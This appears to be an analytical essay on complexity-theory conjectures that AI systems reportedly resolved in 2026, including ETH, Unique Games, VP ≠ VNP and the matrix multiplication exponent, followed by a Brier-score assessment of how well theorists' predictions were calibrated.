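Both companies published Lean proofs. OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but that bound still refutes ETH. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what it should. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien checked the statement in OpenAI's proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

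OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH, to examine the proof with Ryan Williams. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), a news report of 7 November, said the experts had yet to give a verdict, and the three don't seem to have announced one since. Their verdict matters little now because there are simpler proofs. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted one within two days of the announcement. In late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes as 18 pages long and self-contained. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say that the main ideas were their own.

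### How large must a formula be?

OpenAI's algorithm differs from exhaustive search only on formulas too large for any computer to store. Szeider also calculated that the version behind the headline bound tries every assignment on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text does the same on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

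Dias and Lima calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's proof guarantees an improvement over exhaustive search. The main bound contains a hidden constant. If it were 2, the bound would beat $2^n$ only beyond about $10^{32}$ variables. If it were 3, the threshold would be about $10^{126}$, and if it were 10, about $10^{3517}$. They then worked out the constants in the proof itself. For formulas with at most a few clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time stays above $2^n$ until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. This threshold is even larger than Szeider's, because the algorithm can stop being exhaustive search long before the proof guarantees that it is faster.

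These thresholds apply only to the first algorithm, and better ones may follow. But the refutation of ETH hasn't yet improved on the best previous guarantee for any formula that somebody could write down.

### Which problems become easier?

The new algorithm helps with any problem whose inputs can be converted into k-SAT formulas with at most a constant times as many variables as the input has points or items. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives vertex cover and independent set (choosing as many points as possible with no links between them) as examples. Both now have algorithms that take fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps for every $c>0$.

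This can fail if the formula has even slightly more variables. For example, if the chosen points must also form a connected network, the natural formula records each point's parent in a tree connecting the chosen points. Naming a parent takes $\log n$ bits, so the formula has about $n\log n$ variables. The new algorithm saves only a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$ in the exponent, which is less than the factor of $\log n$ that the translation adds, so trying every choice of points is still faster.

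For the same reason, the algorithm does not speed up Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps. In general, a reduction from an NP problem may turn an input of size $n$ into a formula with $n^2$ or $n^{10}$ variables. Fortnow explained that an algorithm would have to solve 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, to solve every NP problem in less than exponential time. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is nearly $n$.

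There is one modest general gain. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result gives a faster way to simulate guessing. If a multitape Turing machine that may guess runs for $T$ steps, an ordinary one can now get the same answer in time

$$2^{O\left(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T}\right)}.$$

### Why a consequence of ETH can still be true

A theorem of the form "if ETH holds, then problem A is hard" remains valid when ETH fails. Its proof turns a fast algorithm for A into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Without ETH, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT is no longer a contradiction, but that doesn't provide a fast algorithm for A. Finding one requires a reduction in the other direction, from A to 3-SAT, or a new idea.

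Many of these theorems also survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990, nine years before ETH. Under SH, for every $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually exceeds $n^c$ for every $c<1$.

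Suppose a reduction turns 3-SAT formulas of size $s$ into inputs of size $N = s^b$ for another problem. An algorithm that solved that problem in time $2^{N^{1/b-\varepsilon}}$ could then be used to solve 3-SAT in time $2^{s^{1-b\varepsilon}}$, which SH rules out. For example, $b=2$ when the other problem is to find a round trip that visits every point once in a network drawn without crossings. ETH implied that this problem takes at least $2^{c\sqrt n}$ steps. SH implies that no algorithm can solve it in only $2^{n^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$ steps, which is almost as strong. Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a headline in which *WIRED* called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

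SH can't replace ETH where logarithmic factors matter. In the $k \times k$ Clique problem, the task is to choose one point from each of $k$ rows of $k$ points so that the chosen points are all linked to each other. Trying every choice takes $k^k = 2^{k\log_2 k}$ attempts, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better. SH doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes $2^{O(k)}$ steps. Nobody has found one, and Szeider has suggested keeping the old lower bound as a separate conjecture. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) instead derives lower bounds from an older assumption, weaker than ETH, that the time needed to find $k$ mutually linked points among $n$ can't be some function of $k$ times a fixed power of $n$.

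SETH also has a possible successor. The new algorithms need a fixed limit on clause length, and Brunner and colleagues point out that a similar hypothesis for clauses of any length is still open. Under that hypothesis, no algorithm decides satisfiability for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ times a polynomial in $m$, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The reduction from satisfiability to Orthogonal Vectors uses one position per clause, whatever the clause's length, so the hypothesis still implies that Orthogonal Vectors takes about $N^2$ steps for $N$ lists, provided the lists have enough positions. The lower bound for edit distance starts from Orthogonal Vectors, so the refutation of SETH has weakened the case for that bound but not removed it.

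| Problem | What the refuted conjecture implied | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Tree edit distance | About $n^3$ (APSP) | False |
| Three of $n$ points on a line | About $n^2$ (3SUM) | Open, without support from 3SUM |
| Vertex cover | $2^{cn}$ (ETH) | False, but SH rules out $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ |
| Round trip in a network without crossings | $2^{c\sqrt n}$ (ETH) | Open, and SH rules out $2^{n^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$ |
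| $k \times k$ Clique | $2^{ck\log k}$ (ETH) | Open, proposed as a conjecture |
| Edit distance | About $n^2$ (SETH) | Open, with support from the version for clauses of any length |

The replacements deserve some caution, because theorists chose them after seeing which statements the new algorithms did not refute. A hypothesis equivalent to SH appeared in a paper by Pasin Manurangsi on 27 October, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Another recent proposal is that satisfiability needs more than $2^{L/(\log L)^c}$ steps for some constant $c$. The new algorithms refute it for every $c$ below 1/2, but it is still open from 1/2 upwards. Refuting SH would take a larger improvement, lowering the exponent by a fixed power of $L$. But the evidence for SH is again mostly that people have failed to find a faster algorithm, and Brunner and colleagues already list weaker hypotheses to use if it is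 refuted.

### Cryptographic assumptions

The security of most encryption and digital signatures also depends on unproven hardness, but the problems must be hard for randomly chosen keys, not just in the worst case. Each scheme uses keys of a fixed size, so an attack can be serious without improving any growth rate. A scheme has $b$ bits of strength if the best known attack takes about $2^b$ steps. Reducing the strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the attacker's work from about $3\times10^{38}$ steps to about $2\times10^{19}$.

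On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. It had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. Two years is short compared with the decades people spent on 3-SAT, so the attack is mainly a warning about new schemes. But unlike the algorithm that refuted ETH, it matters at key sizes people would have used.

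*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026), a survey of recent AI discoveries, mentions a quantum algorithm that attacks problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many cryptographic schemes meant to resist quantum computers rely on these problems being hard. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means 2 to the power of a polynomial in $\log n$, far less than exponential. The survey adds that most of the recent algorithms, though not all, appear to be galactic, meaning that they beat existing methods only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

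In a joint statement about cryptography on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. While access is restricted, most cryptographers can't check which hardness assumptions the findings affect, or by how much.

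## Which conjectures were proved in 2026, and where was the truth harder than expected?

AI systems proved two famous hardness conjectures in 2026, Unique Games in October and VP ≠ VNP in November. OpenAI's model also proved L = RL = BPL, which most theorists had expected to be true, and showed that matrix multiplication is harder than many of them had thought. Although theorists had underrated algorithms in other cases, many had overrated them in this one.

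### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems its model had tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Fortnow wrote the next morning that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

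*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems in the collection as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

Several of the less famous results showed that a task is easier than theorists had known. Fortnow's selection includes an algorithm for Subset Sum that takes $2^{0.49n}$ steps, down from the older method's $2^{n/2}$. Another result concerns unitary operations, the basic transformations that quantum computers perform. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether, for every such operation, some oracle answering yes/no questions would let a quantum computer carry it out in polynomial time. OpenAI proved that one always exists. Aaronson said most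 people in the area had expected the opposite.

The release also contained lower bounds, including a proof that quantum circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd). That question had been open since 1999, and Aaronson said many of his colleagues had been closing in on it.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's proof is a reduction from 3-SAT to systems of equations such as $x_i - x_j = 3$ modulo $p$, where $p$ is a large enough fixed number. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies, say, at least 99% of the equations in the resulting system, and otherwise no assignment satisfies more than 1%.

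Reductions of this type usually start from a problem known to be hard to approximate. They replace each of its variables with a table of new variables meant to encode the old variable's value. The new equations compare entries of these tables. Correct encodings of a good solution should satisfy nearly all the equations. If there is no good solution, every way of filling in the tables should violate most of the equations.

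The Hadamard code is a natural choice of encoding. It writes a value as a string of bits $a$ and has one table entry for every string $x$ of the same length. The entry is 1 if $a$ and $x$ both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. The usual way to check such a table is to pick two strings $x$ and $y$ and test whether

$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y) \pmod 2.$$

This reads three entries, but an equation in a unique game may contain only two variables. A noise test compares just two entries, the one for $x$ and the one for a string that differs from $x$ in a few random places. But if $a$ contains many 1s, even a small change to $x$ alters the entry about half the time, so the test would reject many correct encodings.

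The long code avoids this problem. Its table has an entry for every string with one position per possible value, and in the correct encoding of value $i$, each entry is the symbol in the string's $i$-th position. A small change to the string rarely affects that position. Theorists had used the long code to derive many consequences of the Unique Games Conjecture, but nobody had managed to use it to prove the conjecture itself.

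Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied OpenAI's proof with Khot, Håstad, Minzer and others. On the night of its release, she called the recursive construction "some alien craziness". In a later talk abstract, posted by Aaronson (2026), she describes the proof's main innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test", which replaces the older codes in the NP-hardness reduction. It combines a Hadamard-style table with a check simple enough for a unique game. One ingredient is a quadratic function that behaves "like a linear" one.

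Moshkovitz had never doubted that the conjecture was true, though many of her colleagues had. At least one specialist still thought a proof was far off. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that when Minzer received a message on 11 September asking whether he was close to settling the conjecture, he at first took it for a joke.

### What the proof means for Max-Cut

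Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A random division cuts half the links on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method, based on semidefinite programming.

Their algorithm gives each point an arrow of length 1. A link between two points scores $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point in opposite directions and 0 when they coincide. The algorithm finds the arrows with the highest total score, then separates them into two groups with a random flat cut through the centre. The cut separates two arrows at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/180°$.

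For example, in a ring of five points, the best arrangement sets the arrows of linked points 144° apart, so each link scores about 0.905 and the total is 4.52. Each link is cut with probability $144/180 = 0.8$, so four links are cut on average. Four is the true maximum, because no division can cut all five links.

The ratio of the chance of a cut to the score is lowest at an angle of about 133.6°, where the chance is 0.742, the score is 0.845, and the ratio is about 0.8786. No division can cut more links than the total score, so the average number of links the algorithm cuts is always at least about 87.86% of the maximum.

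Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell had shown that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee any larger fraction. Their reduction creates a point for each string that indexes a long-code table, and mostly links points whose strings differ in about 84.5% of their positions. Dividing the points by the symbol in one position, as a correct encoding does, cuts about 84.5% of the links. A division that doesn't depend much on any one position, such as a majority vote, can cut only about 74.2%. Both percentages, and therefore their ratio, are the same as before.

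Before October 2026, theorists had proved without extra assumptions only that guaranteeing more than 16/17 (about 94.1%) of the maximum cut is NP-hard. OpenAI's proof lowers that threshold to 87.86%. The release also contains direct proofs of the Max-Cut and vertex cover results that don't go through Unique Games. So people who trusted the conjecture for its consequences were right about those too, provided that P ≠ NP.

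### L = RL = BPL

An algorithm with logarithmic memory can toss polynomially many coins, but it can't store all the results. An algorithm without coins can't simulate it by trying every possible sequence of tosses and counting how many lead to "yes", because writing down even one sequence would take far too much memory.

A direct method uses about $(\log n)^2$ bits of memory, and in the 1990s Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou lowered this to about $(\log n)^{3/2}$. For an input of about a million symbols, $\log_2 n$ is 20, so these come to 400 and 89 bits, ignoring constants. The conjecture was that some fixed multiple of 20 bits would be enough. Reingold's 2004 algorithm had achieved this, but only for paths in two-way networks. In a network of one-way links, a random walk can enter a region and never get out, so his method doesn't apply directly.

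OpenAI's proof covers every problem in RL and BPL. According to Aaronson, the truth of L = BPL was "never in serious doubt", though a whole subcommunity had been trying to prove it. Gasarch did express some doubt in 2019, when he remarked that it might not be true. Theorists were right to believe L = BPL, which was an optimistic belief about algorithms.

### VP ≠ VNP

Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs about four hours apart on 23 November. Both show that algebraic circuits for the permanent of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix must be larger than every polynomial in $n$. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds:

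$$\text{Anthropic: } \exp\!\left(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)\right) \qquad \text{OpenAI: } \exp\!\left(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n)\right)$$

Ignoring the hidden constant, Anthropic's bound is $n^{(\log n)^{1/3}}$. The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. But the exponent grows so slowly that, with natural logarithms, it reaches 10 only when $n$ is about $10^{434}$.

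The best known circuits for the permanent have about $2^n$ gates, or about $10^{30}$ for $n = 100$. With its constant set to 1, Anthropic's lower bound for the same $n$ is only about 2,100 gates, fewer than the 10,000 entries in the matrix. The proofs therefore confirm that the permanent is hard, but they leave open whether it is exponentially hard, as many theorists believe.

Aaronson, who had only begun to study the papers, saw similar techniques in both. Each first carries out a difficult "compression" or "shortening", then uses diagonalization, which here means constructing a polynomial that no circuit up to a certain size can compute. That alone would prove only that some polynomial is hard, which theorists already knew. Presumably the compression links this to the permanent by showing that if the permanent had small circuits, other circuits could be shrunk so much that a small one could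 compute the polynomial constructed to be out of reach. Aaronson thought that diagonalization should let the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, but he didn't yet know how they avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier.

The bounds for the permanent don't apply in number systems of characteristic 2, where $1 + 1 = 0$. There $-1 = 1$, so $ad - bc$ equals $ad + bc$, and the permanent is identical to the determinant, which is easy to compute. But Anthropic's paper is titled *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. That claim includes characteristic 2, where a proof needs a different hard polynomial. Valiant had already identified a candidate, a sum over all round trips through a network, which is complete for VNP in every characteristic.

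The result also answers an older question about writing permanents as determinants. For a two-by-two matrix this only takes a change of sign:

$$\operatorname{perm}\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ c & d\end{pmatrix} = \det\begin{pmatrix} a & -b\\ c & d\end{pmatrix} = ad + bc.$$

The smallest determinant that can express the permanent of a three-by-three matrix is seven-by-seven. For an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, OpenAI's October release proved that the determinant's size must grow at least as fast as $n^3$. The previous best lower bound was of order $n^2$. Seven weeks later, Anthropic proved that the size must grow faster than any fixed power of $n$.

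Theorists were right about VP versus VNP, but neither company's proof uses the methods of geometric complexity theory, which was developed to answer the question and was the most popular specific programme in Gasarch's polls.

### Why VP ≠ VNP doesn't prove P ≠ NP

Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that an algebraic circuit must produce the right formula whatever numbers go in, while an ordinary computer can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way. For example, $x^2$ and $x$ are equal when $x$ is 0 or 1, so a program that works only with bits can replace one with the other, but an algebraic circuit can't because they are different polynomials. A shortcut of this kind might make a problem easy for computers and leave it hard for algebraic circuits.

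The permanent is also a counting problem. If every entry of the matrix is 0 or 1, the permanent is the number of ways to choose 1s so that every row and every column contains exactly one chosen 1. Deciding whether at least one such choice exists takes only polynomial time. So even a proof that ordinary computers can't calculate permanents quickly would not imply P ≠ NP, which is about decision problems.

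Peter Bürgisser showed, assuming a generalized Riemann hypothesis, that if VP equalled VNP over the ordinary numbers, polynomial-size Boolean circuits could solve every NP problem. Proving VP ≠ VNP therefore ruled out one way NP problems might have turned out to be easy. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP itself still needs new methods, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

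This makes VP ≠ VNP evidence for P ≠ NP, but not strong evidence. Aaronson had lowered his probability for P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH. When a colleague asked whether the new result made him more confident, he raised it to 96%. A small change is reasonable, because someone already nearly sure of VP ≠ VNP learned little from the proof about whether it was true. The bigger surprise was that anyone could prove such a lower bound.

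### Matrix multiplication is harder than expected

For matrix multiplication, the answer itself was surprising. For decades, every new upper bound on the exponent ω had moved towards the expected value of 2. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), a post by Gasarch, lists the main improvements before October, and OpenAI's results complete the table.

| Year | Who | What they showed |
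|---|---|---|
| – | Schoolbook method | ω ≤ 3 |
| 1969 | Strassen | ω < 2.808 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | ω < 2.377 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | ω < 2.373 |
| 2024 | Alman, Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | ω < 2.37134 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind | ω < 2.37118 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | ω ≤ 2.25 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | ω = 2.25 |

The bound fell by about 0.005 from 1990 to August 2026, then by another 0.121 in October. OpenAI's method came from studying how polynomial multiplication behaves in Strassen's theory of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. The method worked at first only for complex numbers.

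Rafael Pass then found an independent, constructive proof of the result. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other theorists. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every number system. They also showed that this kind of argument can never give an exponent below 9/4, though a different method might.

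OpenAI ruled out ω = 2 on 24 November. It proved that, for every $n \ge 2$, an arithmetic circuit that multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. For $n = 10{,}000$, each matrix has 100 million entries and the lower bound is 500 million. The schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's $2.5n^2$, were only constant multiples of $n^2$ and could not rule out ω = 2.

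The proof works by contradiction, and the outline by Maier has the following steps:

1. Suppose some algorithm multiplies matrices with an exponent below 9/4.
2. Take a network of small tables that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Each table in the network looks at no more than three bits.
3. Use the supposed algorithm to compress this network into a cheaper one, then compress the result again, and so on.
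4. A separate theorem says that such networks can never cost less than a certain power of the word length for each bit of input. Enough rounds of compression would break that limit, so the algorithm can't exist.

The value 9/4 comes from a geometric picture of step 3. The proof assigns each tensor a number that behaves like a distance. Matrix multiplication corresponds to a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms.

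The belief that ω = 2 was therefore an error in the opposite direction to ETH, 3SUM and APSP, because theorists expected a better algorithm than any that can exist. The best exponent known in August 2026, 2.371, was 0.121 above the true value of 2.25, while the conjectured value of 2 was 0.25 below it. A prediction of no further progress would have been closer than the consensus.

Some of theorists' optimistic beliefs about algorithms were correct, including L = RL = BPL. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted another positive result, whose main ideas came from an OpenAI model. They gave a deterministic algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, in time proportional to the network's size. Earlier deterministic algorithms had been extremely close to that speed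 for decades.

The lower bound of $n^{9/4}/2$ applies only to arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or other field elements. Real computers work on bits, and might in principle gain from tricks that have no arithmetic equivalent. Nobody has proved a bound anywhere near $n^{9/4}$ for Boolean circuits. Gasarch, writing in Computational Complexity, thought that the same bound probably holds for Boolean circuits and that a proof would probably take a long time, though his own advice was to "wait 35 days".

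### Are "pretty" exponents more likely to be right?

Before these lower bounds, theorists often had to guess whether the best known algorithm was also the best possible. In his October post, Gasarch described an informal rule that the best known bound might be optimal if it is a "pretty" number, but almost certainly isn't if it is an ugly one. Nobody thought 2.371177 was the optimal exponent for matrix multiplication. When OpenAI reached 2.25, Gasarch found it pretty enough to be optimal, and said he would believe it was if nobody improved on it within 23 days.

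That deadline passed on 17 November, a week before the proof, so the rule worked. But Gasarch had expected either a better algorithm or no progress for years. He wrote that it "never occurred" to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. He compared the situation to the problem of dividing any angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass. For a long time people were sure that it was impossible, but had no idea what a proof would look like.

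His other examples are less encouraging. One is a version of the travelling salesman problem in which a direct trip is never longer than a detour. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast algorithm whose route is at most 1.5 times the shortest. Some people thought no fast algorithm could do better and tried to prove it. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the ratio by $10^{-36}$, which makes no practical difference but shows that 1.5 was not the limit. Klein now expects the best possible ratio to be 4/3, which is also a pretty number.

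The other example is multiplying two $n$-bit numbers. Schönhage and Strassen conjectured in 1971 that this is possible in $O(n\log n)$ steps, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found such an algorithm in 2019. The bound looked like a natural stopping point. OpenAI's October release then reduced it to

$$O\!\left(n(\log n)^{1-\kappa}\right), \qquad \kappa = 2^{-82},$$

and other contributors soon raised $\kappa$ to $2^{-14.38}$. Even then, ignoring constants, the saving reaches a factor of 2 only when $\log n$ is about $2^{21{,}000}$. Nobody knows where the improvements will end.

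The rule also fails on other conjectures settled in 2026. The conjectured exponents of 2 for 3SUM and 3 for APSP were pretty but wrong. The guess ω = 2 was also wrong, though it is prettier than 9/4. The Max-Cut threshold of 0.8786 looks ugly, but it is the right one if P ≠ NP. Like 9/4, it has a geometric explanation. An explanation of why an algorithm stops at a number is better evidence than how the number looks. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam had partly explained 9/4, and nobody had a comparable explanation for ω = 2.

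### What the AI systems did not settle

The day after the October release, Aaronson took some comfort that three problems were missing from it, "surely not for lack of trying": P versus NP, whether P = BPP, and whether NEXP has polynomial-size circuits. P versus NP was still open in early December, and the results that followed on ETH, VP ≠ VNP and matrix multiplication don't settle the other two.

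P = BPP, the polynomial-time counterpart of L = BPL, is a claim of easiness, but theorists believe it mainly because of a hardness conjecture. Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed in 1997 that if some problem solvable in time $2^{O(n)}$ needs circuits of exponential size, then P = BPP. Instead of tossing coins, an algorithm could use such a problem to generate bits that look random to any polynomial-time computation.

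Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo showed that a proof of P = BPP would also imply that NEXP has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits, or both. This used to be a reason to expect any proof of P = BPP to be very difficult. Since November theorists have known that the permanent has no such circuits, so a proof of P = BPP would no longer have to give a new lower bound of this kind.

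Theorists can prove so little about Boolean circuits that they cannot yet rule out small circuits for every problem in NEXP, although almost nobody believes such circuits exist. NEXP contains problems whose evidence can take exponential time to check. A circuit family may use a completely different design for each input length, even if nobody can find those designs.

Williams's method for ACC⁰ would give the lower bound for all polynomial-size circuits if somebody found a satisfiability algorithm for them that was even slightly faster than trying every input. The algorithm that refuted ETH isn't enough, because it is no faster than trying every input on circuits with many more gates than inputs.

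## How well calibrated has the field been?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time. Eight well-known conjectures in complexity theory were resolved in October and November 2026, but hardly anyone had put a probability on them beforehand. Ryan Williams had for a few, in his 2018 table. For most other theorists, the record shows at best which side they were on, and sometimes they said so only afterwards.

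### Scoring Williams's table

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

$$B = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens. If a statement's real chance of being true is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ can expect a score of $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. This is lowest when $p=q$, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

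Four entries in the table now have answers: ETH, SETH, a variant called NSETH, and L ≠ RL. NSETH says that, as clauses get longer, even an algorithm that can guess needs close to $2^n$ steps to confirm that a k-SAT formula has no solution. OpenAI's algorithm refuted NSETH too, because it can do this much faster without guessing. Williams's figures for these four are unconfirmed, unlike his 80% for P ≠ NP, so the scores are provisional.

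| Statement | Williams, 2018 (unconfirmed) | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 70% | False | 0.4900 |
| SETH | 25% | False | 0.0625 |
| NSETH | 15% | False | 0.0225 |
| L ≠ RL | 5% | False | 0.0025 |

The average is 0.144, clearly better than 0.25. But one algorithm refuted the first three statements, so they are really one event, and the result depends on how that event is counted in the average.

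| What represents the refutation | Williams's score, with L ≠ RL | Always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ETH, SETH and NSETH separately | 0.144 | 0.25 |
| The average of ETH and SETH | 0.139 | 0.25 |
| ETH alone | 0.246 | 0.25 |
| SETH alone | 0.033 | 0.25 |

With ETH alone, Williams practically ties with someone who has no opinion. He would have done worse than that person with any figure for ETH above 70.5%, and at 80%, the most that his figure for P ≠ NP allows, he would have scored 0.321. He once moved his figure for P ≠ NP by five percentage points after a friend objected, so a result that depends on half a percentage point doesn't mean much.

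Williams's figures imply a 25% chance that SETH was true, a 45% chance that ETH was true and SETH false, and a 30% chance that both were false. He was right about SETH, and few theorists had argued against it for as long, but he thought the most likely outcome was that SETH would fail and ETH survive. Somebody who knew nothing and gave each possibility a third would have rated the actual outcome, that both were false, slightly more likely than he did.

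He did very well on L versus RL, although that was an easy question. Aaronson said the answer had never been in serious doubt.

Williams would probably object to any of these scores. In a passage quoted on Computer Science Stack Exchange (2019), he cared more about the "relative measure between problems" than about the numbers. Nobody can test his ordering yet, because all four settled statements were false as he worded them, so there is no settled true statement that he should have ranked above them.

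### How little two events can show

Williams gave ETH a 30% chance of being false. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should get a result like his fairly often, so it doesn't show that he was overconfident.

The refutation of ETH counts more heavily against anyone who was surer of it than Williams. He had given the actual outcome a 30% chance, while a theorist who was 95% sure of ETH had given it 5%, so the refutation favours his forecast by 6 to 1. Compared with the forecast of a theorist who was 99% sure, it favours his by 30 to 1. Even so, a theorist who makes many 99% forecasts should occasionally be wrong.

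If a forecaster assigns 80% to each of $n$ independent statements, chance makes the share that turn out true vary by about $0.4/\sqrt n$. For a test to distinguish a true rate of 80% from one of 60% with any confidence, the gap of 0.2 should be at least twice that variation. This requires about 16 statements, and Williams's table has so far provided two events.

### Did theorists expect too much hardness or too little?

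Even without probabilities, errors can be counted by direction. Each row of the next table is one event. One algorithm for a triangle problem refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures, and one algorithm for satisfiability refuted both hypotheses, ETH and SETH.

| Question | What theorists expected | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH and SETH | ETH widely believed, SETH disputed | Both false | Expected too much hardness |
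| 3SUM and APSP | Widely believed | Both false | Expected too much hardness |
| Matrix multiplication exponent ω | 2 | 9/4 | Expected too little hardness |
| Unique Games | Divided | True | Right, for those who believed it |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | True | Right |
| L = RL = BPL | True | True | Right |

So theorists were wrong on three of the five questions where they mostly agreed. Two of those errors underrated algorithms and one overrated them.

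The evidence for what people expected is much better in some rows than in others. Gasarch wrote down his belief in ETH, 3SUM and APSP about two years before the refutations, and Computational Complexity published the draft unchanged. The strongest testimony about ω = 2 came only after the answer was known. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, written the day after OpenAI ruled out ω = 2, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence that ω=2" and that he was always sceptical. He says he saw no strong argument for either ω > 2 or ω = 2. That is a good reason for a probability near 50%, and his colleagues should have been near 50% too.

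The errors also differ in size. The expected exponent for matrix multiplication was too low by exactly 0.25. For 3SUM the expected exponent was 2, and the new algorithm shows only that the true value is at most 1.9992. The error is therefore at least 0.0008, but it could be much larger, because nobody has proved a matching lower bound. A prediction of "within 0.01 of 2" would not yet have been refuted. Yes/no conjectures about exact exponents are easy to refute, and a range with a probability attached would have shown more about what theorists thought.

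Adding other results changes the count. Most people in the area expected a negative answer to Aaronson and Kuperberg's question about quantum operations, and OpenAI proved a positive one, so this is another case where researchers expected too much hardness. A conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 counts on the other side. It says that if a polynomial of degree $d$ in many yes/no variables stays between 0 and 1 and isn't nearly constant, at least one variable has an influence on it no smaller than 1 over some polynomial in $d$. They had shown that this would rule out quantum algorithms that answer a yes/no question about most inputs by looking at vastly fewer bits than an ordinary algorithm needs.

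Aaronson's prediction was right, and he reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that most of his colleagues had not believed in such speed-ups. Counting both quantum results, theorists were wrong on four of seven questions.

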